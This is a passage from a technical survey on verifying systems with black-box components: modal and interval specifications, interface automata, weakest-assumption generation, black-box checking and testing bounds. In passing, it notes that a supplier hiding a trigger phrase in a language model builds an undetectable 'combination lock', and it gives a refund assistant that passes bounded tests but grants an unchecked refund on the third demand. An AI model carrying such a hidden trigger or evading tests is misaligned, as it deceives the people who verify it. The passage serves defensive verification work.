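Only *refund* belongs to both vocabularies. The result has six states and fifteen steps, nine of them required. The refund from (Checked, Ready) is optional because the service must accept it but the assistant need not offer it. If the shop changed its own specification to require the refund, the joint step would become required too. (Checked, Paying) has no refund step because the service does not accept refunds while it is paying.

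The shop wants to know that every confirmed payment belongs to a checked order. Neither specification is enough to prove this alone, because the assistant's does not include confirmations and the service's does not include checks. In the composed specification, a confirmation can occur only when the service is in Paying. The service enters Paying only through a refund, and a refund can be sent only from Checked. The property therefore holds over every permitted path.

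It also holds for whatever the two suppliers deliver, as long as the assistant and the service each conform to their specifications. If the two take a joint step, each specification permits its own component's part, so the composed specification permits the step. If the composed specification requires a step, each specification requires its own component's part, so both components offer it. These are the two clauses of refinement, so the pair is an implementation of the composed specification and has every property that all such implementations share.

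Beneš, Černá and Křetínský consider a designer who has a partial specification of one component and some guarantees about the behaviour of a third-party component, and who wants to prove that the two interact correctly whatever the hidden details are. They prove that a linear-time property holds for every implementation of the composed specification if and only if it holds for every pair of conforming components.

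The argument just given proves the "only if" direction. For the converse, suppose some implementation of the composed specification has an infinite run that breaks the property. That run uses only permitted steps, so an assistant and a service that each offer everything their specifications permit can follow it together. This conforming pair therefore breaks the property.

### Systems that no pair of components produces

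The result needed a proof because composed specifications allow too much. Antonik and colleagues give an example that we can adapt to the shop by changing both components.

The new assistant may offer a check, and after a check it must offer both a refund and a refusal. The other component is now the order database, which must offer two *check* steps. One leads to a state where the database must offer a refund and must not offer a refusal, and the other to a state where it must offer a refusal and must not offer a refund. The two components share all three actions.

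Both *check* steps are optional in the composed specification because the assistant need not offer a check. The specification therefore allows a system that has the first *check* step but not the second, where a check can lead to a refund but never to a refusal.

No actual pair behaves like that. If the assistant offers no check, the pair does nothing. If it offers one, the database provides both outcomes, and a check can also lead to a refusal. The composed specification records the two steps as separate options, although the assistant's supplier settles both with a single decision.

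As a result, a tool that uses only the composed specification can't prove some properties of available steps, even when they are true of every pair. One example is "If a check can lead to a refund, a check can also lead to a refusal." For such properties, a true verdict is still trustworthy, but an unknown verdict may just mean that composition has lost information. Linear-time properties are unaffected because the extra system lacks some runs but has none that a real pair couldn't have.

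In 2008, Antonik and colleagues listed as open the related question of whether any algorithm can decide if a given implementation of a composed specification comes from a pair of components.

### Who controls each step

The composition rules in the payment example implicitly assume that *refund* is a joint step, taken only when both the assistant and the service are ready. In fact, the assistant sends the refund instruction and the service has to handle it. When the assistant reaches Checked while the service is still in Paying, the composed specification contains no refund step, so in the model the assistant waits until the service is ready. An actual assistant might send the instruction anyway, and the service might lose it, reject it or crash.

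Interface automata, which de Alfaro and Henzinger introduced in 2001, separate the actions that a component receives (inputs) from those that it produces (outputs). The environment cannot block a component's outputs, so an output causes an error if it arrives when the receiver is in a state that does not accept it as an input. Omitting an input from a state therefore requires the environment not to send it in that state, while omitting an output guarantees that the component will not produce it there.

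Because the original theory had no required outputs, a component that accepts every input and never produces an output satisfied every specification. *Modal Interface Automata* (Lüttgen and Vogler, 2013) adds must and may to the theory, so that every listed input is required and each listed output is either required or optional. An implementation may also accept inputs that the specification does not list.

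Composition now takes an extra stage. After building the pairs of states, a tool marks as errors the pairs in which one component may send something that the other does not accept. It then works backwards and removes every pair from which the components could reach an error through their own outputs or internal steps, which the surroundings can't prevent. The surroundings can withhold an input, so if an input leads to a removed pair, the tool deletes that input from the composed specification. The surroundings must then not send it.

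For the assistant and the payment service, the customer's request is an input and everything else that the assistant does is an output. The pair (Checked, Paying) is an error, because the assistant may send a refund that the service does not accept. The tool also removes (Open, Paying), since the assistant can move from there to the error by checking the order. It keeps (Idle, Paying), because only a customer's request can lead from there to the error, and deletes that request from the pair. Under the composed specification, the system works as long as no customer makes a new request while a payment is pending.

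The same two components had no problem under the earlier rules. The rules differ on whether the assistant waits for the service. That is a fact about the real assistant, and model checking the first model could not have revealed it.

If the start pair disappears, the components are incompatible and no surroundings can prevent an error. If it remains, the shop can replace the assistant's specification with any refinement of it, by a theorem of Lüttgen and Vogler. The refined assistant is still compatible with the service, and the new composition refines the old one. The shop therefore doesn't have to analyse the whole system again when the assistant is updated, as long as the new version meets the same specification.

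An earlier combination of interface automata with must and may lacked this guarantee, as Lüttgen and Vogler show with a small example. A receiver never accepts the message *a*. A sender accepts an input *i*, after which it may send *a*. Together they might reach an error after *i*, so the composed specification omits *i*, and in that theory omitted inputs are forbidden. A safer sender that accepts *i* but never sends anything refines the first sender and makes the error impossible. But its composition with the receiver accepts *i*, so the new composition does not refine the old one. Letting implementations accept unlisted inputs removes the problem.

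An interface specification of this kind is one way to write an assume-guarantee contract, under which the component meets a guarantee if its surroundings meet an assumption. In the example, the assumption is that no request arrives while a payment is pending, and the guarantee is that the assistant never sends a refund that the service can't accept. The contract guarantees nothing if the assumption fails, so somebody has to make sure it holds. The shop could put a queue in front of the assistant to hold requests back until the service is ready. The queue's guarantee would then satisfy the assistant's assumption.

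Chains of contracts need care because they can be circular. Suppose the assistant guarantees that it will reply if the service eventually confirms, and the service guarantees that it will confirm if the assistant eventually replies. They can both satisfy their contracts while each waits forever for the other.

### Several agents with strategies

When several components have their own goals, we may want to know what one of them can achieve whatever the others do. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) extends the distinction between must and may to this question. A strategy tells an agent which action to take after each possible history. A must-strategy uses only actions that are certain to be available, and a may-strategy can use any that might be. "The agent has a strategy to achieve *p*" is true if some must-strategy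 achieves *p* over every outcome that may occur, and false if every may-strategy definitely fails.

One test of the method used a scheduler that shares a processor among competing processes and must never let two processes hold it at once. Without abstraction, the check took most of an hour or longer for three processes and hit the three-hour limit for four. With nine processes, the full model had 2,817 states and 5.9 million transitions. An expert's rule for merging states reduced this to 12 states and 123 may-transitions, and the check returned the correct verdict, true, in under 30 seconds.

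However, building the small model took another 18 minutes because the tool first had to construct the full one. With ten processes, the full model no longer fitted in memory. The method therefore helps when the complete system is known but too large to check. For a black box, there is no full model, so the must- and may-actions would have to come from a specification.

Belardinelli and colleagues also generated 10,000 random formulas about the scheduler and got a definite verdict for 83% of them. That is encouraging, but because the formulas were random and covered only one system, the result is weak evidence of how often the requirements engineers write would get an unknown verdict.

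*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) allows more than three truth values, for example with a separate value for facts on which two sources conflict, and treats must and may as a special case. The computation needed for checking grows only linearly with the number of values.

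## What must the component guarantee, and can testing show that it does?

The shop wrote its specification by hand, and nothing ensured that the requirements were the right ones. A specification can be so strict that it rejects good components, or so loose that it lets the whole system fail. When the rest of the system is known, an engineer can compute what the unknown part must guarantee.

The answer depends on the system around the component as much as on the component itself. Xie and Dang, in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components*, give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and exploded less than a minute into its flight in June 1996. Its developers had reused software from Ariane 4 without substantially testing it in the new rocket.

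### The weakest assumption

For a known system *M* and a safety property *P*, the weakest assumption is the loosest condition on an unknown component that still ensures the combined system satisfies *P*. Formally, it is a transition system *A* over the actions that *M* exchanges with the component, such that for every component *C*, *M* running together with *C* satisfies *P* if and only if *C* satisfies *A*. In an assume-guarantee contract for *M*, *A* is the assumption, and it is computed rather than guessed.

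Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute what the learned component must guarantee in an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. The component, a 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet, takes a camera picture of the taxiway and estimates the aeroplane's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aeroplane moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The aeroplane must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

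The controller and the aeroplane's motion are ordinary engineering, and the paper models them as transition systems. It does not model the camera or the network, so the network may report anything at any time. The simplest version divides the distance into three bands (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line) and the heading into three ranges (left, straight and right). This gives nine possible reports. The controller has three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right.

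The algorithm has four steps:

1. Combine the model of the controller and aeroplane with an automaton that enters an error state as soon as *P* fails. Hide every action that is not part of the interface with the unknown component.
2. Merge all the states that the same sequence of visible actions can reach, which makes the model deterministic. If one of the merged states is the error state, treat the whole group as an error, because that sequence no longer guarantees safety.
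3. Where a state has no step for some visible action, add one that leads to a new state from which everything is permitted. The known part never takes these steps, so there is no reason to restrict them.
4. Delete the error state and every step into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

For TaxiNet, the assumption over the network's reports has seven states, one for each combination of band and heading that the aeroplane can safely reach in the model. The nine reports fall into three groups of three, by the command they trigger. For example, "centre, straight", "left band, heading right" and "right band, heading left" all trigger the command to go straight, so the assumption treats them alike.

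The aeroplane starts on the centre line, heading straight, where any first report is safe. If that report makes the controller turn right, the aeroplane ends up in the right-hand band, heading right. Going straight would then take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the permitted angle, so the next report has to be one of the three that make the controller turn left. These include the correct report, "right band, heading right", and the incorrect report "centre, heading right".

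Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute a version of the assumption that includes the aeroplane's actual position and heading, and they extract requirements for single pictures from it. For instance, if the aeroplane is in the right-hand band and heading right, the network must give one of the three reports that lead to a left turn. Developers can test these requirements on labelled pictures in any order, whereas the assumption concerns whole sequences of reports. The requirements are somewhat stricter than the assumption, so a network that meets all of them also meets the assumption.

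The method still works when distance is divided more finely. With 101 distance bands, the network has 303 possible reports, and the model of the controller and aeroplane has 92,709 states. The assumption has only 301 states, and the tool computed it in 82 seconds.

The weakest assumption contains only may-transitions, so a network that never reported anything would satisfy it. In the model, the aeroplane does not move until the controller has a report, but a real aeroplane would keep rolling. Someone therefore has to add the requirement that a report arrives in time after every picture.

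### Enforcing the assumption instead of proving it

If the camera and network satisfy the assumption, the whole system is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that they do, because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and all the outside conditions. They propose using the assumption as a run-time monitor that follows the network's reports and aborts as soon as one violates the assumption.

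This kind of monitor works with any network, but a bad one will trigger it constantly. In a probabilistic model of the system, the chance of an abort approached certainty as the aeroplane taxied for longer, but it rose more slowly with the more accurate of two networks.

The monitor has to rely on the network's reports because the system has no other source for the aeroplane's position. Leaving the actual positions out of the assumption can only make it stricter, and for some systems no condition on the reports alone is enough. The monitor also depends on the model of the aeroplane's motion. If a real turn moves the aeroplane two bands instead of one, the monitor will keep permitting reports that match a position the aeroplane has already left.

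### Two other ways to derive a condition

Xie and Dang start from the same question but design the condition so that tests can determine whether it holds. Their unknown component is a deterministic machine that answers each input with one output, and the known host system moves according to that output. Their method collects all the paths through the host that would show a requirement to be true, and labels them with the inputs and outputs they involve. If some path needs no exchange with the component, the requirement holds whatever the component does. If there is no path, the requirement fails. In the remaining cases, the tester feeds the component the inputs along each path and checks whether it gives the necessary outputs.

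This also works for liveness properties. In one example, the host passes messages to the component, which answers each *send* with yes or no, and after a no the host tries again with the next message. Does a message eventually get through? Only a component that answers no for ever can prevent it. Nobody can test for ever, but suppose the component has at most *m* states. If it answers no *m* times in a row, it must have returned to a state it was in before, and since it is deterministic it will repeat itself. (The paper prints *m* − 1 in place of *m*, which is one too few: a component with two states can refuse once and then accept for ever.)

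For a host with *n* states, the longest test for a liveness property takes on the order of *n* × *m*² exchanges, according to Xie and Dang. The alternative, reconstructing the entire component by testing and then running a model checker, wastes tests on functions that the host never uses.

Menghi (2015), in *Dealing with Incompleteness in Automata Based Model Checking*, considers a designer who has left parts of a single automaton blank. The thesis gives the example of a procedure for sending a message, with a first attempt, a second attempt, success and abort. Both attempts are blank states, and the designer will later replace each with an automaton. Menghi, Spoletini and Ghezzi (2016), in *Modeling, refining and analyzing Incomplete Büchi Automata*, define a run that passes through a blank state as only a possible run. They allow a blank to become several states or none when it is replaced,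 but every other state must keep exactly one counterpart. If the verdict on a property is unknown, the method computes a constraint for each blank. The designer can then check a proposed replacement against its constraint without checking the whole system again.

Menghi tried this on 240,000 combinations of random models and properties, and about half the verdicts were unknown. In those cases, checking a replacement alone was faster than checking the completed model about 95% of the time. However, many of these faster checks were easy. In about 85% of the cases, the verdict was still unknown after the replacement, mostly because other blanks remained. When the replacement led to a definite violation and the tool had to do the full computation, checking the replacement alone was faster only about 60% of the time. Menghi also found the constraints hard to read.

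The method requires the replacement to be given as an automaton, which the supplier of a closed component does not provide. The designer could still use the constraint as a requirement, but would have to find another way to check it. Xie and Dang check the closed component itself, but their result depends entirely on knowing *m*.

### "Can" is easier to show than "cannot"

Testing can show that a component violates a may-specification if it takes a forbidden step during a test. But testing can't show that the component will never take one, unless something limits what the component could be. For example, if the refund assistant pays a refund on an unchecked order once, we know that it can do so, but a million attempts without such a refund don't rule it out.

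The same asymmetry applies to a component's internal states. In *Bisimilar States in Uncertain Structures*, Rot and Wißmann (2023) consider a tester who wants to know whether two sequences of inputs have put a deterministic black box in the same state. If a further input produces different outputs after the two sequences, the states are different, and no later observation can change that. If the outputs have agreed so far, the tester may not yet have tried an input that distinguishes the states. Without knowing how many states the box has, the tester cannot be certain that the two are the same. The tester also cannot group states by whether their outputs have agreed so far, because one state may agree with two others that are known to differ.

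A combination lock shows how many tests a black box can require. It is a machine with *n* states in a row, in which one particular input leads from each state to the next and every other input leads back to the start. Only the correct sequence of *n* − 1 inputs reaches the last state, where the fault is. With *p* possible inputs, there are *p*ⁿ⁻¹ sequences of that length, and until the tester tries the right one, the lock behaves like a machine without the fault. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) use this in *Black Box Checking* to prove that any method of checking a black box takes time exponential in the number of states the box might have.

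They call combination locks pathological, and prove that for almost all randomly constructed machines, testing finds a fault in polynomial time. This is reassuring about accidental faults, but a supplier who hides a trigger phrase in a language model has deliberately built a combination lock.

### The price of allowing for extra states

If the number of states is limited, a finite set of tests can be complete, meaning that a component that passes them all is certain to match a given model. Suppose the model has *l* states and the component may have up to *n*. An unexpected behaviour might appear only after a specific sequence of inputs that starts from one of the known states and runs through the *n* − *l* extra ones. The tester therefore has to bring the component to each known state and try every sequence of *n* − *l* + 1 inputs from there. Peled and colleagues, drawing on earlier work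 by Vasilevskii and Chow, give the total amount of testing as the order of *l*² × *n* × *pⁿ*⁻*ˡ*⁺¹, where *p* is the number of possible inputs.

Each extra state therefore multiplies the work by slightly more than *p*. The table applies the formula to a model with ten states and ten possible inputs, ignoring constant factors:

| Extra states allowed | Inputs to try | Time at 1,000 inputs a second |
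|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 110,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 1.2 million | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 1.5 billion | 17 days |
| 10 | 200 trillion | 6,300 years |

Real components often have more than ten inputs. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) work with programs that have up to 200 inputs. They report that they could run complete test methods of this kind only for sequences of at most two arbitrary inputs.

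A guessed limit is also risky. If it is too low, a component that should have failed passes the tests, and if it is too high, the tests never finish.

### Black-box checking

So far the tester has needed a model to compare the component with. Automata learning builds one from the component's answers. Peled and colleagues combine it with model checking and testing in a loop that they call black-box checking. They assume that the component is deterministic, that the tester knows all its possible inputs and can always reset it to its start state, and that it has at most *n* states. The loop then runs as follows:

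1. Learn. Feed the component sequences of inputs, resetting it before each one, and construct a small automaton that fits all the answers.
2. Check. Run a model checker on this automaton and the property.
3. Replay. If the model checker finds a counterexample, try it on the real component. If the component behaves as the automaton predicted, the violation is real and the search is over. If not, the automaton is wrong, and the failed prediction goes back to step 1 as a correction.
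4. Compare. If the model checker finds no counterexample, test whether the automaton matches the component. Assume first that the component has no more states than the automaton, then one more, and so on up to *n*. Any mismatch goes back to step 1. If there is none, the component has the property.

For a liveness property, the counterexample ends in a cycle that repeats forever. The tester replays the cycle *n* + 1 times, which is enough to show that the component can stay in it.

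Suppose the shop tests an assistant that accepts two inputs, a question and a demand for a refund on an unchecked order. It answers every question and refuses the first two demands in a row, but grants the third. The first automaton has a single state, where the assistant answers questions and refuses demands, and the model checker finds nothing wrong with it. The assistant passes the tests that allow for one state, which try each input once, and those that allow for two, which try every pair. Tests that allow for three states include three demands in a row, and the assistant grants the refund. If the shop had set *n* to 2, it would have declared this assistant safe.

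If the component has a fault, the time the loop takes depends on the component's actual size, not on *n*. If it has no fault, the loop must still rule out all the larger machines, which takes the time shown in the table. If nobody knows a limit on the component's size, the tester can run the loop for as long as time allows. Any safety violation it finds is real. If it finds none, either the component is correct or both its size and its shortest violation exceed some bound, which grows with the time spent.

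### How well the loop finds faults in ordinary programs

The original proposal runs the model checker on every intermediate automaton, but most users of automata learning have run it only once, on the final one. Pellen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 77 models that earlier projects had learned from real implementations of Bluetooth, the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and industrial controllers. Together, these models had 310 known violations of their safety requirements. Pellen and colleagues also added a monitor that checks every answer against the requirements as it arrives, and repeated each run with 50 random seeds.

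For the 118 violations where the tool could also learn the full model, checking every intermediate automaton found the violation with 3% of the queries needed to learn the full model, on average, and 53% in the worst case. A rough automaton is often enough to reveal a violation. The programs had 210 states on average, but the automaton had only about 17 when it revealed a violation. The largest program had 3,966 states, and automata with about 14 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 requirements.

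The hardest programs were 30 controllers from the industrial track of RERS 2019, a verification contest. Pellen and colleagues report finding 96% of the 182 safety violations in them, many in programs too big to learn in full. They describe the 96% as an average over the 50 runs, but their other totals suggest that it is the share found by all the runs combined, or 176 violations. A single run found about 150 on average, or 82%, which is still a strong result for a method that uses only inputs and outputs.

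The saving almost disappears when there is no fault to find. For programs that satisfied at least one of their requirements, the whole process took on average 92% of the queries that plain learning took, and in one case 117%. These figures leave out the most demanding part, because the experiments ran on simulated programs whose models were known, so the tool could stop as soon as its automaton was correct. A tester with a real black box gets no such signal and has to decide when to give up. Pellen and colleagues think it is usually unrealistic to assume a known limit on the number of states, and argue that black-box checking should mainly aim to find faults quickly.

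### What changes when the component is learned

All 77 programs are conventional, deterministic software, each with a finite list of inputs and a finite number of states. Black-box checking has no finite list of inputs for a camera network or a language model.

For SSH, a small program called an adapter translates each abstract input, such as "request a key exchange", into an actual message, and one message can reasonably represent the others of its type. For TaxiNet, the abstract input would be something like "right-hand band, heading straight", which covers an enormous number of pictures that differ in light, weather and skid marks. In the data that Păsăreanu and colleagues used, the network placed about 40% of the pictures from the right-hand band in the centre, so a tester who tries one picture from each class learns very little about the rest.

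TaxiNet has no memory, and each estimate depends only on the current picture, so as a machine it has one state. A limit of *n* = 1 is correct, but a complete test suite still has to include every possible picture. For a language model, the number of states is also a problem, because its answer can depend on everything earlier in the conversation, and every different conversation may be a different state.

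Resetting the component can also be harder. Starting a new conversation resets a language model, unless the surrounding product stores memories between conversations or the supplier replaces the model halfway through the tests. A replacement would make the learning algorithm combine answers from two different components into one automaton.

Determinism matters most for the replay step. If a conventional program does not reproduce a counterexample, the automaton was wrong. A language model's words are usually sampled at random, so an assistant that refuses a refund on the replay might pay it on the next attempt. Correcting the automaton after one refusal could therefore remove a real violation from it. Pellen and colleagues list nondeterminism, along with data and timing, among the main remaining challenges in automata learning.

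If a tester sees a learned component violate a requirement, the violation is as real as in any other component. But if the component behaves randomly, one violation shows only that the probability of a violation is above zero. The engineer also needs to know whether that probability is one in ten or one in a million.

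## How do probability intervals describe a component that acts at random?

The simplest model of a system that moves at random is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, and a probability *p*(*s*, *t*) for every pair of states that the next step from *s* leads to *t*. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1 and don't depend on how the system reached that state.

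An interval Markov chain gives a lowest and a highest value for each probability instead of a single number. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and call this state *s*. At each step the car stops safely, stays in *s* because the detector's report was unclear, or crashes. The engineer knows only these bounds:

| Step from *s* | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| stop safely | 0.6 | 0.8 |
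| stay in *s* | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| crash | 0.05 | 0.2 |

An ordinary Markov chain implements this specification if each of its probabilities lies in the corresponding interval. One implementation has the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. No implementation has the highest value in every row, because 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3 and the probabilities must sum to 1.

*Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991) proposed models of this kind as a specification language. In their version, each step carries a set of allowed probabilities, and an interval is the simplest useful case. The paper shows that its test of whether a process meets a specification generalises the exact comparison of two random processes. This is analogous to the test for modal transition systems, which Larsen and Thomsen had introduced three years earlier.

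### How intervals express must and may

A lower bound above zero makes a step required, because every implementation then takes it with positive probability. An upper bound of zero forbids the step. An interval from zero to some positive number makes it optional. All three steps in the table are required, including the crash. Narrowing an interval refines the specification. An optional step becomes required when its lower bound rises above zero, and forbidden when its upper bound falls to zero.

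A positive lower bound on an action's probability can guarantee a liveness property that a must-transition can't. In a modal transition system, the refund assistant could offer *check* for ever and never take it. Suppose instead that an interval specification gives *check* a probability of at least 0.1 each time the assistant acts in Open. The chance that it still hasn't checked the order after *k* of these actions is at most 0.9ᵏ, which is about 1 in 38,000 for *k* = 100. This bound approaches 0 as *k* grows, so the assistant eventually checks with probability 1.

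Because probabilities must add up to 1, intervals can make a step required without saying so explicitly. If a state has only two steps, with the intervals [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.7], both steps are required even though both intervals include 0. The second step can have probability at most 0.7, so the first needs at least 0.3. The first can have at most 0.5, so the second needs at least 0.5. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) shows two states with quite different intervals that allow exactly the same set of distributions.

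An interval specification can also contradict itself, unlike a modal transition system. The lower bounds on the steps out of a state must add up to at most 1, and the upper bounds to at least 1. A state that breaks this rule is harmless if an implementation can give every step into it probability zero. *Parametric Verification* (André, Knapik and colleagues, 2019) reports that polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether an interval Markov chain has any implementation and produce one if it does.

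### Computing the worst case

Let *x* be the highest possible chance that the car ever crashes, starting from *s*. To find it, we rank the three outcomes by how bad they are. A crash counts as 1, a safe stop as 0, and staying in *s* as *x*, because the car then faces the same danger again. We then share out the probability:

1. Give each step its lower bound: 0.6 to stopping, 0.1 to staying and 0.05 to crashing. This uses 0.75 and leaves 0.25.
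2. Give as much of the rest as possible to the worst outcome. The crash can take 0.15 before it reaches its upper bound of 0.2.
3. Give what remains to the next worst. Staying in *s* takes the last 0.10, which brings it to 0.2, and stopping safely keeps 0.6.

This gives *x* = 0.2 + 0.2*x*, so *x* = 0.25. To find the lowest chance, we distribute the 0.25 of probability left over after the minimums in the opposite order. We add 0.2 to the probability of stopping safely, which raises it to 0.8, and the other 0.05 to the probability of staying, which raises it to 0.15. The probability of crashing remains at its minimum of 0.05. Then *x* = 0.05 + 0.15*x*, so *x* is about 0.059.

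Setting both bad outcomes to their upper bounds would give 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. This overstates the danger because it leaves a probability of only 0.5 for stopping safely, and the specification guarantees at least 0.6.

The two results give a verdict of true, false or unknown. "The car crashes with probability at most 0.3" is true because every implementation meets that bound. "At most 0.05" is false because no implementation meets it, and "at most 0.1" is unknown because some do and others don't.

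In a larger model the states depend on one another, so a tool can't usually solve them one at a time. Robust value iteration starts with a value of 1 for the crash and 0 for everything else. In each round it recalculates every state by the three steps above from the previous round's values. For the car the successive values of *x* are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, so each round removes four fifths of the remaining error. The main extra work compared with the same method for exact probabilities is sorting the outcomes.

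Sorting avoids a search that could be enormous. The worst distribution is always at a corner of the set the intervals allow, but there can be a great many corners. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of examples in which their number grows exponentially. With 21 possible next states, each with the interval 1/22 to 3/22, the paper's formula gives nearly 3.9 million corners.

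### Adding a choice of action

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) adds actions to the chain. For every state *s*, action *a* and next state *t*, it has a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving to *t*. For each pair (*s*, *a*), the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. In Hashemi and colleagues' description, a policy first picks an action, an imaginary player called nature then picks a distribution that fits the intervals, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution.

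Suppose the car in *s* can either keep its speed, with the intervals in the table, or slow down. Slowing down leads to a safe stop with a probability in [0.5, 0.6], to staying in *s* with one in [0.3, 0.4], and to a crash with one in [0.08, 0.1]. The method above gives these ranges for the chance of ever crashing:

| Policy in *s* | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| always keep speed | 0.059 | 0.25 |
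| always slow down | 0.118 | 0.167 |

A cautious engineer assumes that the probabilities are the worst for the car within their intervals and chooses to slow down, which guarantees a crash probability of at most 0.167. If the probabilities are the best for the car, keeping speed is better. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, calls these two cases the pessimistic and the optimistic nature. For a given policy, the true result lies between the results in these two cases, whatever the true probabilities are within their intervals.

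The actions need not belong to a controller. Hashemi and colleagues list three uses of the model. In control design, the engineer looks for a policy that makes success as likely as possible under the worst probabilities the intervals allow. In the verification of parallel systems, the actions stand for the unpredictable order in which the parts run, so the engineer assumes the worst about both actions and probabilities. In the third use, the designer can choose probabilities within the intervals and looks for ones that work whatever the order of events. The first two uses are the natural ones for a bought-in detector, because the intervals describe what the engineer doesn't know about its errors, and the engineer's side can't choose the error probabilities.

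Value iteration approaches the answer but never quite reaches it, and Badings points out that nobody can say in advance how many rounds will be enough. A common remedy is to run a second calculation that starts too high, and to stop when the two meet. When the policy can choose between actions, the high estimate can get stuck. Suppose the goal is to reach a safe place and the policy can keep the car waiting indefinitely. If the estimated probability of arriving after waiting starts at 1, it can stay at 1 in every round, even though a car that waits forever never arrives. Bahmani and colleagues shrink the high estimate slightly in every round so that the calculation always ends. The value it returns is never above the true one, and the engineer can bring it as close as needed by shrinking the estimate less in each round.

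### One unknown chain, or a new choice at every step

An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 can mean that the probability has a single value in that range for as long as the system runs, or that it may take a new value in the range at every visit to the state. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues call these readings "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step" in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017), while Hashemi and colleagues call them static and dynamic resolution. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) calls an interval chain an "Uncertain Markov Chain" under the fixed reading and an "Interval Markov Decision Process" under the changing one, even though the chain has no actions to choose from.

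Suppose the refund assistant grants each request with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. How likely is it to grant the first request and refuse the second? If the probability has one fixed value *p*, the answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. If the probability can change between requests, the answer can be as high as 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 or as low as 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

For many safety questions, the two readings give the same answer. Bart and colleagues prove that they agree on the highest and lowest probability of ever reaching a given kind of state, such as a crash. In the car example, they agree because nature's worst choice in *s* depends only on how bad the next states are. That doesn't change over time, so nature gains nothing by varying its choice. In the example with two customers, nature does gain, because it can remember which customer the assistant is serving.

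A deadline also makes the readings differ, because the worst split can depend on the time left. For example, a warehouse robot at a junction waits with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise enters one of two corridors, with an unknown split between them. In the long corridor it is certain to collide two steps later. In the short one it collides at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise gets through. If the split is fixed, the highest chance of a collision within three steps is 0.5, reached when the robot always takes the long corridor. If the split can change, the highest chance is 0.625, reached when the robot takes the long corridor if it enters at the first step and the short one if it enters at the second, when the long one would take too much time. Without the deadline, both readings give 1. Badings states the general rule that a fixed choice of probabilities is enough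 to produce the worst case for measures without a time limit, but with a limit on the number of steps, the choice may need to depend on the time left.

The changing reading is safer for a learned component. A trained network's weights don't change between updates, which suggests one fixed probability, but if a state covers a whole box of distances, the error rate depends on where in the box the car is on each visit. The changing reading also includes the fixed one as the case where the probability is the same every time. A bound that holds under the changing reading therefore holds under both, though it may be too pessimistic. Hashemi and colleagues use the changing reading because it is easier to compute with, and note that the fixed one is often intractable.

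### Why a lower bound of zero causes trouble

Many tools accept only intervals whose lower bound is above zero. Before calculating probabilities, such a tool searches the graph of possible steps for states from which the property is certain or impossible. The search is fast because it ignores the size of the probabilities, but it is valid only if every implementation has the same graph. A lower bound of zero breaks this condition because an implementation can then give the step probability zero, which removes it from the graph.

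The refund assistant in Open either asks for a receipt or checks the order. If the interval for *check* is [0.001, 1], every implementation eventually checks with probability 1. If it is [0, 1], an implementation can keep the probability at 0 forever, so the guaranteed chance of a check drops to 0. An engineer who changes 0 to 0.001 so that the tool accepts the model would therefore get a guarantee of 1 when the correct answer is 0. The error is smaller when there is a deadline. For a check within 100 actions, the change raises the guaranteed chance from 0 to about 0.095.

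Bahmani and colleagues work out how much depends on whether a step's lower bound is zero. They call an IMDP stable if every step has either a lower bound above zero or an upper bound of zero. In must-and-may terms, a stable model has no optional steps. Their results concern complex requirements such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again". A tool checks such a requirement by running the model together with an automaton, a machine that follows the run and accepts it if the requirement holds. The most compact automata have to guess how the run will continue, and whether a guess is harmless depends on the opponent the automaton faces.

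The problem arises even for a requirement that can't fail, such as "the alarm sounds either infinitely often or only finitely often". One automaton for this requirement accepts every run in which the alarm keeps sounding. It may also guess at any moment that there will be no more alarms, and it then accepts only if the guess is right. If the probability of an alarm in each step has a lower bound above zero, the alarm is certain to keep sounding, and the automaton accepts without guessing. If the interval is [0, 0.5], nature can keep the probability at 0 until the automaton guesses, and then raise it to 0.5 so that the alarm sounds. The automaton then rejects the run, and if it never guesses, it waits forever without accepting. The tool therefore reports a guaranteed probability of 0 for a requirement that every run satisfies.

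Bahmani and colleagues prove that the compact automata that work for ordinary Markov decision processes also give the right answer for stable models. Models with optional steps need automata whose guesses succeed against any opponent, and these can be much larger. A standard shortcut, which finds the states from which the policy can make success certain and then computes the chance of reaching them, also fails for models with optional steps. In one example it gives 1/3, while the best policy succeeds with probability 2/3. For the general case, Bahmani and colleagues translate the model into a game between policy and nature, which can be exponentially larger than the model.

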